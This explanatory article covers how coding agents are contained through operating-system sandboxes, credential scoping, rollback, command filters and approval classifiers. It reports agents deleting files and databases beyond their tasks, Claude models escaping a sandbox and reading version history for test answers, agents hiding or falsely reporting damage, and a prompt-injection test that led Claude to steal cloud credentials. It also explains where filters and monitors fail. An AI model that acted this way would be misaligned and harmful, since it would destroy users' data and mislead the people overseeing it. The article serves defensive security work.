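# Sandboxing, credential scoping and rollback for autonomous coding agents

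## What a coding agent can do on a computer

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. When a developer asks for a bug fix or a new feature, the agent uses the same files and programs the developer would. A wrong command from the agent therefore does as much damage as one typed by the developer. Agents have deleted personal files and live databases, including one database on the app-building service Replit and one belonging to the company PocketOS.

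Three kinds of technical containment limit such damage. A sandbox confines the agent to part of the machine, with limits enforced by something outside the agent, usually the operating system. Credential scoping restricts what the agent's keys and passwords allow it to do in the places it can reach. Rollback returns files or data to an earlier state after something goes wrong.

### One task through the agent loop

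In an invented example, a small web shop keeps its code in a project directory on a developer's laptop and its customers' orders in a live database at a cloud provider. One of the shop's automated tests, which checks that a 10% voucher brings a €50 basket down to €45, has started to fail. The developer starts a coding agent in the project directory and asks it to fix the failure.

A model on its own only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, turns some of that text into action. It gives the model a list of tools, and the model can answer with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as OpenAI built it, and other products work in much the same way:

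1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, a note on the current directory and the developer's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call. Here the model returns a call to run `npm test`, the command that starts the shop's tests.
3. The harness runs the command. Depending on its settings, it may first show an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse the action.
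4. It appends the command's output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now contains the name of the failing test and the wrong price.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and control goes back to the developer.

For a request like this one, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives six plausible steps: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Longer tasks can take hundreds of tool calls before the developer sees a closing message. That message reports on the work, but the real output is the changes the commands have already made on the machine.

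The model also keeps no memory between queries. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, as Bolin explains, and when the conversation nears the model's maximum length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may disappear at this point. If the developer typed "don't touch the live database" in the morning, that instruction may no longer be in the prompt by the afternoon.

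### Built-in tools and the shell

Built-in tools are one of the two main routes the harness gives the model to the computer's files. They are functions inside the harness for common operations such as reading, writing and searching. Claude Code's Edit tool, for example, replaces one piece of text with another. According to Anthropic's documentation, the edit fails if the old text doesn't exactly match text in the file, or if it appears more than once and the call doesn't ask to replace every occurrence. Because the harness carries out the operation, it can check which file will change, and how, before making the change. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a harness can therefore apply a rule to each path that allows the operation, refuses it or asks the user.

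The other route is the shell, which lets the model do far more. A shell is a program that takes typed commands and starts other programs, such as `rm` to delete files, `git` to manage versions of the code, or a database client to change records. With the shell tool, the model can start any program on the machine, including one it has just written. The harness receives only the text of the command, which may reveal little about what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project has defined under that name. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, the ordinary command for building a project in the Rust language. If the project depends on a malicious package, that package's build script can read the user's private login key and alter the shell's configuration, even though the command looks harmless.

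Agents can't easily do without the shell, because built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations and software work often requires others. The share of work done through the shell seems to be growing. According to Anthropic's tool reference, Claude Code on macOS and Linux no longer uses its dedicated search tools by default and instead runs `find` and `grep` through the shell.

Users can give an agent more tools by connecting MCP servers, which are separate programs that link the agent to outside services through the Model Context Protocol. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

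### Whose privileges a command has

A process is a running program. To open a file or a network connection, it must request access through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and checks whether the process is allowed that access. For files, the check depends largely on which user the process belongs to. When one process starts another, the new one is called its child process. On Linux, a child inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page.

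In the web shop, the developer's terminal starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts `npm`, and `npm` starts the test script. All of these processes run under the developer's account, so, as Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Unless someone has set up a sandbox or a separate account, the kernel does not distinguish the agent from the developer and cannot apply stricter rules to it.

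A coding agent running under a developer's account can open much more than the code it is working on, including other projects, family photographs, the settings of every installed program and saved credentials. A credential is a key, token or password that a service uses to verify who is making a request. Developers' machines tend to hold many of them. The folder `~/.ssh` holds keys for logging in to other computers, the file `~/.aws/credentials` holds keys to an Amazon cloud account, and many projects keep a database password in a file called `.env`. Once the developer has logged in to a cloud provider from the command line, any later command under the same account can usually use that login. The provider receives a valid token and has no obvious way to tell whether the developer or the agent wrote the command.

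Damage outside the project is common. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases of actual harm or demonstrated attack whose scope they could establish, 42% involved damage outside the project. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell expands a bare tilde to the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

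Some products limit these privileges by default. Codex runs local commands in a sandbox that lets them edit files only within the workspace, the agent's project directory. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation, programs that those commands start, such as `git` or a test runner, inherit the same limits. The user can remove these limits by switching to a full-access mode. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor enable a sandbox for shell commands by default but may offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot require the user to turn one on, and OpenCode has none.

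A harness may also appear to confine the agent to a folder when it doesn't. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started. But this boundary is only a permission prompt, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

### Three questions about an agent's access

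Software teams usually keep several copies of a system. Development is where programmers try things out, often on their own laptops and with invented data. Staging is a rehearsal copy that closely resembles the real system. Production is the live system and data that real users depend on. A command written for one copy may need only a different address and password to run on another.

Suppose the voucher test fails because the development database lacks a column that the new code expects. The model returns a call to reset the database, which deletes every table and rebuilds the empty structure from the code. On a development copy, this is routine and takes seconds. But suppose the developer looked up a customer's order the day before and left the production database's address and password in the project's `.env` file. The same command then reads that file, connects to the production database,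 and deletes every order the shop has ever taken.

This accident raises three questions about what the agent can reach, what it may do there, and whether the result can be undone. Each has its own technical answers, and a control that addresses one well may do nothing for the other two.

| Control | What can the agent reach? | What may it do there? | Can the result be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sandbox | Only the permitted directories, for writing and sometimes for reading | Anything, including deletion, in the directories where it can write | No |
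| Read-only database account | Still the production database | Read records; the database refuses changes | The account restores nothing, though it leaves no changes to reverse |
| Backup | No limit | No limit | Yes, back to the moment of the copy |

In a case like this, people overrate the file sandbox more often than any other control. It would have protected the developer's photographs and other projects but not the orders, because the reset sends a message over the network to a remote database and changes no file on the laptop. To stop the reset, the sandbox would also need egress control, which limits the outside destinations a process can contact. Claude Code's sandbox has both file limits and egress control. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, it approves no network domains in advance, and its default file limits apply mostly to writing. Sandboxed commands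 can still read most of the computer, including `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh`, until the user blocks those paths.

A read-only account lets the agent query the database but not change it. The agent can look up how the shop stores vouchers, but the database rejects the reset. The agent can still read every customer's name and address, which matters if it can send them elsewhere. The account helps only if the agent can't reach a stronger credential, such as the production password in `.env`.

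The backup lets the shop recover from a reset but does not prevent one. If the last backup was made at 3 a.m. and the reset runs at 2 p.m., restoring it loses eleven hours of orders unless the shop also kept a log of the changes since. If the agent's own credentials allow it to delete the backup, there may be nothing to restore. The undo features of coding agents do not solve these problems. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic states that it cannot do the same for remote databases, other online services or deployments.

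Limiting which systems the agent can reach comes first, because a system it cannot contact needs no further rules. Sandboxes, egress control and virtual machines (isolated computers in software) set these limits. Most useful work requires reaching some systems, and the scope of each credential determines what the agent may do there. Checkpoints (saved states of the agent's working files) and backups help repair harm the agent still causes with access that someone granted on purpose.

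### Where the harm comes from

In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's engineers sort the risks by origin: the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

Users can cause harm through an agent deliberately or carelessly. For example, the web shop's developer might approve a destructive command without understanding it, or ask the agent to bypass a check that has become annoying.

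The model can also take a harmful action that nobody asked for, as in the database reset. Some of these mistakes are simple errors of scope. Zhong and colleagues collected a report of an agent that was asked to find a file in the project and searched the whole home directory. Better models make fewer obvious errors, but Anthropic thinks they still pose a risk because they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Its engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

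Outside attackers can use conventional methods, such as the malicious package in the `cargo build` example. They can also use prompt injection, an attack specific to language models. They plant instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. This is possible because when the agent opens a web page or a file, the harness appends the contents to the same prompt that holds the developer's request, and the model receives both as text. Labels in the prompt mark where each piece came from, and the model is trained to give the pieces different weight, but it does not always do so. Zhong and colleagues found injected instructions in project files, in web pages and in issues on GitHub, where many projects keep their code and discuss bugs. In the web shop example, the attacker's text could be in the documentation for a voucher library, which the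 agent opens while looking for the bug.

The three origins can mix. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's own staff by emailing an employee a prompt and asking them to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repetitions, Claude completed the theft 24 times. Because the user had entered the attacker's instructions, a defence that checks whether the agent is following the user's wishes could not detect the attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft, namely egress control to block the transfer and file limits to stop the agent from reading the keys.

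Such limits reduce the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access, whether or not anyone can work out who is at fault. Anthropic treats risk as having two parts, the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Its engineers write that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the potential damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. They now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

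For the web shop, the blast radius of an agent with the developer's full privileges covers every order, the cloud account and everything on the laptop that the developer's account can change. If the agent instead runs in a file sandbox, with egress control that allows connections only to the database and a read-only account as the only credential it can reach, it is just as likely to make a mistake, but the worst it could do is ruin the project directory. The developer could restore most of that directory from version control, provided that a copy of the history exists somewhere the agent can't write.

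## Why limits are placed outside the model

Without a sandbox, the web shop's developer could try to protect the production database by using a better model, writing "never touch the production database" in the project's instructions, having the harness refuse dangerous commands, or reading every command before approving it. The argument for containment is that each of these measures sometimes fails. Models sometimes take actions that nobody wanted, written instructions and command filters don't reliably prevent this, and people who approve many prompts stop reading them. If so, something other than the model and the reviewer has to enforce some limits, whatever the model outputs and whatever the reviewer approves.

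The best-supported of these premises is that command filters are weak. Good evidence that reviewers are inattentive is recent, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing those reviewers with software.

### How models damage files

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blog posts and a public database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as flaws with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

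Many reports have more than one cause, so the counts overlap:

| Source of the failure | Reports | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails that failed (147), rules too rigid for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval of everything (80), prompts too uninformative to judge (31) |

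The wrong actions include deleting files that the user had asked the agent to archive, and wiping a drive because of a quotation-mark error in a command. In 42% of cases, the harm extended outside the project. Where the researchers could establish whether the user got the data back, 40% of cases involved permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial), and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Users can't count on the agent to report the damage. Where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%.

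These percentages are not failure rates per session, because people post about a wiped drive but rarely about a session that went well, and nobody knows how many sessions produced the 290 reports. The same bias probably inflates the 40%, since people are less likely to report a loss that `git checkout` repairs in a second. A GitHub issue is also usually a complaint to the maker of the harness, which may raise the harness count. The study does show that these failures happen across 13 different harnesses and that some are permanent.

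*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled tests of four agent products on harmless tasks in which it was easy to do too much. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory that contains some trash and `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products deleted that file. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on which harness ran it.

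The researchers built every scenario around a trap and switched off the products' approval checks, so rates should be lower in ordinary work. Newer models may also do better. But the first premise holds as long as the rate is above zero and the damage would be unacceptable even once.

### Written instructions

One result from the same benchmark complicates the argument because it suggests that clear instructions can work very well. When the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code's rate of overstepping was 0.0%. The rate rose to 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed only that statement.

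Prompt instructions can limit an agent only if the user thinks of the boundary beforehand and the instruction stays in the prompt. Real sessions often don't meet these conditions. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the harness had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation. In 38, the model ignored it. One agent wrote that it gets absorbed in the problem and skips checking the rules.

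A developer also gets no sign of whether anything enforces a written rule. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions for Claude Code, and found 870 security rules in them. Only about 4% to 16% matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how close a match had to be. A permission rule can block the exact command named in "Do not run rails credentials", but the built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they can't inspect the contents of a commit. The percentages are rough because the sample came from GitHub's search results and the extraction method found only about two thirds of the eligible rules.

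Yan's finding also shows a limit of containment. If most of the rules developers write have no built-in equivalent, switching on a sandbox will not enforce them. Developers have to restate the aim of each rule as something a machine can check, for example by keeping secrets out of the agent's reach.

### Filters on command text

A command filter compares the text of a shell command with a list of patterns, then allows the command, refuses it or asks the user. Claude Code ships with about 150 such rules and Codex with 120. The text of a command doesn't always reveal its effect, so a filter can allow harmful commands and block harmless ones.

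Many commands can have the same effect. A filter that blocks `rm` still allows `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that calls `os.remove`, and an agent whose first attempt fails may well try one of these next. A command's effect can also vary between projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles the program again. A project file called the Makefile determines what `clean` deletes, which could be the `build` directory in one project and the source code and its entire version history in another. The filter receives the same text in both cases. In the web shop, a filter that refuses any command containing `DROP TABLE` will still allow `npm test`, even if the test script begins by resetting the database.

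Replacing the patterns with a language model doesn't solve this if the model also gets only the text. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't. Each is paired with a task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. With five approval systems that judge from text, harm occurred in 62.7% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% without approval. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where the danger is often easier to spot, harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% with the same five systems, compared with 19.7% without approval.

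Asking a model to read the referenced files and predict the effects cut harm on the hidden-tool tasks to 3.9%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command first in a container with no network access and gives a second model a summary of what changed. If that model objects, Caper restores the earlier state. This cut harm to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. The researchers designed both the system and the test, and ran each task once, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Caper can safely run a command before judging it only because the container confines the effects and a snapshot can reverse them.

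Filters still help against ordinary carelessness, but it is a mistake to treat them as a boundary. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules that let its engineers' agents run common read-only commands outside the sandbox and that block or hold specific dangerous ones.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. The usual evidence is Anthropic telemetry showing that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

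Neither number shows that people have stopped reading. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even an attentive reviewer might approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they do object to some proposals. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, so the gap between the approval rates for prompts and plans is a poor measure of how carefully they review.

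The same article reports an experiment that provides much better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

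That decline is approval fatigue, but the high miss rate at the start matters more. Even fresh reviewers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer would presumably take more care with their own production database. The design of the prompts is probably another reason. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

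Users also try to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which amounts to allowing anything. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

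### What a sandbox changes

A sandbox checks what a process tries to access rather than which command was run. If a process tries to change a file outside the workspace, the operating system blocks it, whether the attempt came from `rm`, a Python script or a compiled program. The block doesn't depend on the model following an instruction or on anyone reading an approval prompt.

Many products let some commands run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user can click to approve a command that runs without it. Such a limit constrains the model but still depends on the reviewer's judgment. Organisations can remove that dependence with settings that users can't override, as OpenAI does when it restricts its staff's Codex sessions to sandboxed modes.

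The best-known figure for the benefit of sandboxing is the 84% drop in permission prompts that Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports from the company's internal use. The figure measures interruptions, though people sometimes cite it as a safety result. Prompts fell because commands inside the sandbox no longer needed approval, and a harness that never asked for permission would show a 100% reduction. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of accidents before and after, nor test whether its staff read the remaining prompts more carefully. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), cutting the number of prompts improved security only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The figure does show that a sandbox can remove many of the interruptions that drive people to turn protection off.

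### When the sandbox gets in the way

Zhong and colleagues found that the sandbox didn't fit the work in 41 of their 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds or access to the graphics processor. After repeated offers to rerun failed commands without the sandbox, users turned it off entirely. Other sandboxes were too permissive, and the agent deleted project files that it was allowed to change without ever leaving the sandbox.

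This objection is serious because a sandbox that people disable protects nothing, but it is more about where to draw the boundary than whether to have one. If the sandbox lets the web shop's agent reach the test database and the package registry, the developer has less reason to switch it off, though it also protects slightly less. A company's security team can avoid the problem by setting rules that nobody can switch off, but developers then get stuck when a legitimate task needs more access, unless someone can grant an exception quickly.

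### Auto mode and its catch rate

A boundary also can't block one action while allowing another that uses the same access. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent deletes branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their laptop. A network limit that lets the agent send work to that server also permits the deletion. Preventing it requires comparing the action with the request.

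Claude Code's auto mode replaces the human approver with a model. It became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Read-only tools and file edits inside the project run without a check. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block the action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action, and it removes tool outputs because they might contain injected instructions.

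The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, tuned to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning. If the action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user.

Anthropic's often-quoted catch rate of about 83% comes from an early test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the cases it missed, it identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

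Later tests give very different results:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research with Anthropic, synthetic attacks after improvements | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, as reported by Machine Heart | 81% |

The last row comes from an independent stress test summarised in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the misses were changes the agent made through file edits, which never reach the classifier. Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode on their tasks with hidden harm, using other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, and 62.7% of the tasks ended in damage. Auto mode seems good at recognising commands that look dangerous, but much weaker when the request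 is ambiguous or the harm lies in code that the command runs.

Auto mode still looks like an improvement over the typical human reviewer. Paid testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have used the two for different work.

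With a miss rate of 17%, about one in six dangerous attempts gets through. That may be acceptable when version control can reverse the damage, but not when the attempt would delete every order the shop has taken. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

OpenAI's Auto-review combines a sandbox with a model that reviews requests to leave it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval to leave. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven, and only three of the refusals ended with a question to the user. It also caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behavior. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the reviewer evaluates only requests to leave the sandbox, so the agent can still ruin files in the workspace without review.

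### Watching and interrupting

People may also pay more attention than the approval figures suggest. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, citing usage data from Anthropic, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced checking each step with intervening when the work goes off course.

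Watching an agent and interrupting it is a sensible way to supervise a refactoring that is slowly going wrong. But the user has to notice the problem, which Anthropic expects to become harder as agents write more complex commands and people run several agents at once. The user also needs time to act, and a database reset finishes in seconds, before anyone could read the command and stop it.

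## Restricting files and processes with the operating system

An operating-system sandbox is a set of limits that the kernel applies to a running process and to every process it starts. These limits work even when nobody reads a command in time to stop it.

An approval prompt acts only before a command runs, whereas a sandbox limits what the command can access while it runs. Codex has a separate setting for each, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A user can turn off all prompts and keep the sandbox, but the agent must then work without access to anything the sandbox blocks.

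A container also relies on the kernel to limit processes, but gives them a separate set of files, usually with their own copies of the programming tools. An operating-system sandbox runs the command among the developer's own files and tools. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the reasons for this choice: developers change their laptop's setup whenever they like, reproducing it in a container takes work, and some workflows need tools that run on the laptop itself. The drawback is that the policy has to block access to everything on the laptop that the agent shouldn't touch.

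### One command from the harness to the kernel

Suppose the web shop's agent runs `npm test` in a sandbox that permits writing only in the project directory.

1. The model returns a tool call with the text `npm test`. The harness, which runs outside the sandbox with all the developer's privileges, translates its policy into rules that the operating system can enforce.
2. The harness creates a new process for the command. The rules take effect before any of the command's own code runs.
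3. The process starts a shell, the shell starts `npm`, and `npm` starts the test script. Each child inherits the rules from its parent, just as it inherits the developer's user ID.
4. The test script saves a report in the project's `coverage` folder. To do so, it makes a system call, a request to the kernel, to open a file for writing. The kernel checks both the developer's ordinary permissions and the sandbox's rules. Both allow it, so the file opens.
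5. The script also tries to add a line to `~/.zshrc`, the settings file of the developer's shell. The ordinary permissions allow this but the sandbox's rules don't, so the kernel returns an error and the file stays as it was.
6. The harness appends the error to the prompt. The model can drop the change, look for another way, or request to run the command outside the sandbox, which normally brings up an approval prompt.

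In the second step, the limits must be in place before the command starts, because otherwise it could act without them. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a research sandbox in which the new process waits until its supervising program signals that setup is complete.

The limits apply only to the processes that the command starts. A program that was already running keeps its own privileges, and a sandboxed command can sometimes send it requests. For example, the container system Docker runs a background service, and the `docker` command sends it requests through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer. Anthropic warns that allowing access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the host system. The `docker` command doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running it outside, where none of the sandbox's limits apply.

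### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt is the sandboxing framework built into macOS. It takes a profile, a text listing which operations to allow or deny on which paths. A much simplified profile for the web shop could look like this:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/shop"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/shop/.git"))
(deny network*)
```

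When two rules conflict, the later one applies. This profile blocks all writing, then allows it in the project, then blocks it again in `.git`, where Git keeps the project's history. Codex passes a similar but much longer profile to the system program `sandbox-exec`, which starts the command under that profile. Because the profile is text, the harness can write a new one whenever the policy changes.

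Seatbelt needs no installation, but some programs don't work under it. Anthropic lists `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` among the tools that may fail to verify secure connections, and for most setups it advises running them outside the sandbox. This is risky because `gcloud` and `terraform` can delete cloud servers and databases.

### Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. The process creates a ruleset that lists the kinds of access to restrict, such as writing and deleting, and the directories where they remain allowed. Once the process applies it, the kernel denies those kinds of access everywhere else.

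A process can add rulesets but can't remove them. An access succeeds only if every ruleset allows it, so adding a ruleset can only tighten the limits. The harness can therefore apply a ruleset before starting an untrusted command, and the command can't loosen the limits by changing its own rules.

The first version of Landlock covered files, and later versions added network ports and some forms of communication between processes. An old kernel may therefore enforce only part of a policy. Sandlock does not start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, so that a user never gets a weaker sandbox than the policy describes.

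Seccomp, another kernel feature, filters system calls. It can, for example, block every call that opens a network connection, whichever program makes it. According to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, in November 2025 Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network access.

Seccomp is a poor way to control access to particular files because its filter receives only the memory address of a file's name, not the name itself. Seccomp can pause the call while a supervising program reads the name, but another part of the sandboxed program could change the name after the check and before the kernel reads it again. Wang and Zheng therefore leave file paths to Landlock. Their supervisor handles decisions that must be made at run time, such as whether a program may contact a particular server. It copies the server's address, checks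 the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself, so a later change to the original has no effect.

Claude Code's sandbox on Linux uses an optional seccomp filter to block Unix sockets, including Docker's. Users who haven't installed the filter don't have this protection.

### Bubblewrap's private view of the disk

Bubblewrap is an open-source Linux program, run as `bwrap`, that gives a process its own view of the disk. Linux keeps a table of which disks and directories appear where, and a process can have a private copy of that table. For the web shop, bubblewrap would build the view in layers:

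1. It shows the whole disk, read-only.
2. It shows the project directory again in the same place, this time writable, and does the same for `/tmp`, where programs keep temporary files.
3. It shows `.git` again inside the project, read-only.
4. It starts the command in this view.

The command can still read the developer's photographs but cannot change them, although programs outside the sandbox can. Codex also uses bubblewrap to give the command a private list of processes and, when network access is off, a private network with no outside connection.

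Containers use the same kernel features as bubblewrap to build their views. In practice, a process under bubblewrap sees the developer's own disk, while a process in a container sees a separate set of files.

Bubblewrap needs a kernel feature called user namespaces to build the view without administrator rights. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 and later stop bubblewrap from using this feature, so an administrator has to add an exception before Claude Code's sandbox will work there.

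### Restricted tokens on Windows

Sandboxing Codex was harder on Windows. In September 2025, Windows users could either approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions. David Wiesen of the Codex team explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why none of the built-in options suited a coding agent. AppContainer is meant for applications whose needs are known in advance, but an agent may start any program. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so the agent wouldn't be working on the developer's actual files, and Home editions of Windows don't include it. Integrity labels would have opened the project directory to every low-trust program on the computer.

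OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for Codex around write-restricted tokens. On Windows, each process carries a token that records its user and groups, and each file has a list of the identities that may use it. Codex creates an artificial identity, `sandbox-write`, and gives it permission to write in the workspace but not in `.git`. When a process with a write-restricted token tries to write to a file, Windows checks that both the user and at least one identity on the token's restricted list have permission. That list includes `sandbox-write`. A write to the developer's photo folder fails because the developer has permission there but no identity on the list does. The list also includes "Everyone", which suggests that any folder open to all users stays writable.

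The first version of this sandbox had no reliable way to block the network. It set environment variables that pointed ordinary tools to a dead address, but a program could ignore them and connect directly. Windows Firewall can block a user but can't target a restricted token, so Codex now runs commands under one of two extra user accounts that it creates, and the firewall blocks one of them. Setting this up takes administrator rights. A new Windows account also can't open another user's personal folder, so OpenAI had to grant the sandbox accounts the broad read access that sandboxed commands have by default on macOS and Linux.

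On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox runs only in WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows. Windows may be getting better built-in support for sandboxing. Unsloth, which makes software for training and running language models, uses a sandbox called MXC, which it describes as official Windows software that comes preinstalled from Windows 11 24H2 onward.

Speed is rarely a good reason to leave any of these sandboxes off. Unsloth reports that bubblewrap adds 50 milliseconds per call, Seatbelt 110 and MXC 164. With MXC, a session with 200 shell commands would take about 33 seconds longer. Wang and Zheng measured about 5 milliseconds for Sandlock, and starting a Docker container on their computer took about 44 times as long as starting a sandboxed command.

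### The defaults in Codex and Claude Code

Codex and Claude Code use much the same mechanisms on macOS and Linux, but their default policies differ.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on from the start? | Yes | No, the user has to enable it |
| Where can commands read? | Nearly everywhere the user's account can | Nearly everywhere the user's account can |
| Where can commands write? | The workspace, including temporary directories such as `/tmp` | The directory where the agent started, and its subdirectories |
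| What stays protected inside the writable area? | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Claude Code's own settings files |
| Can commands use the network? | No | Only after approval of each new domain |

The setting in the first row probably matters most, since it determines whether any of the other limits apply to users who keep the default settings. Codex recommends letting the agent write in the workspace if the folder is under version control, and read-only mode otherwise. This is sensible, because version control lets the developer undo bad edits.

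Both products protect their own settings so that a sandboxed command can't loosen the policy for the next one. The `.git` directory needs similar protection because it can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a commit. If the agent could add a hook, the script would run with the developer's full privileges the next time they committed from an ordinary terminal.

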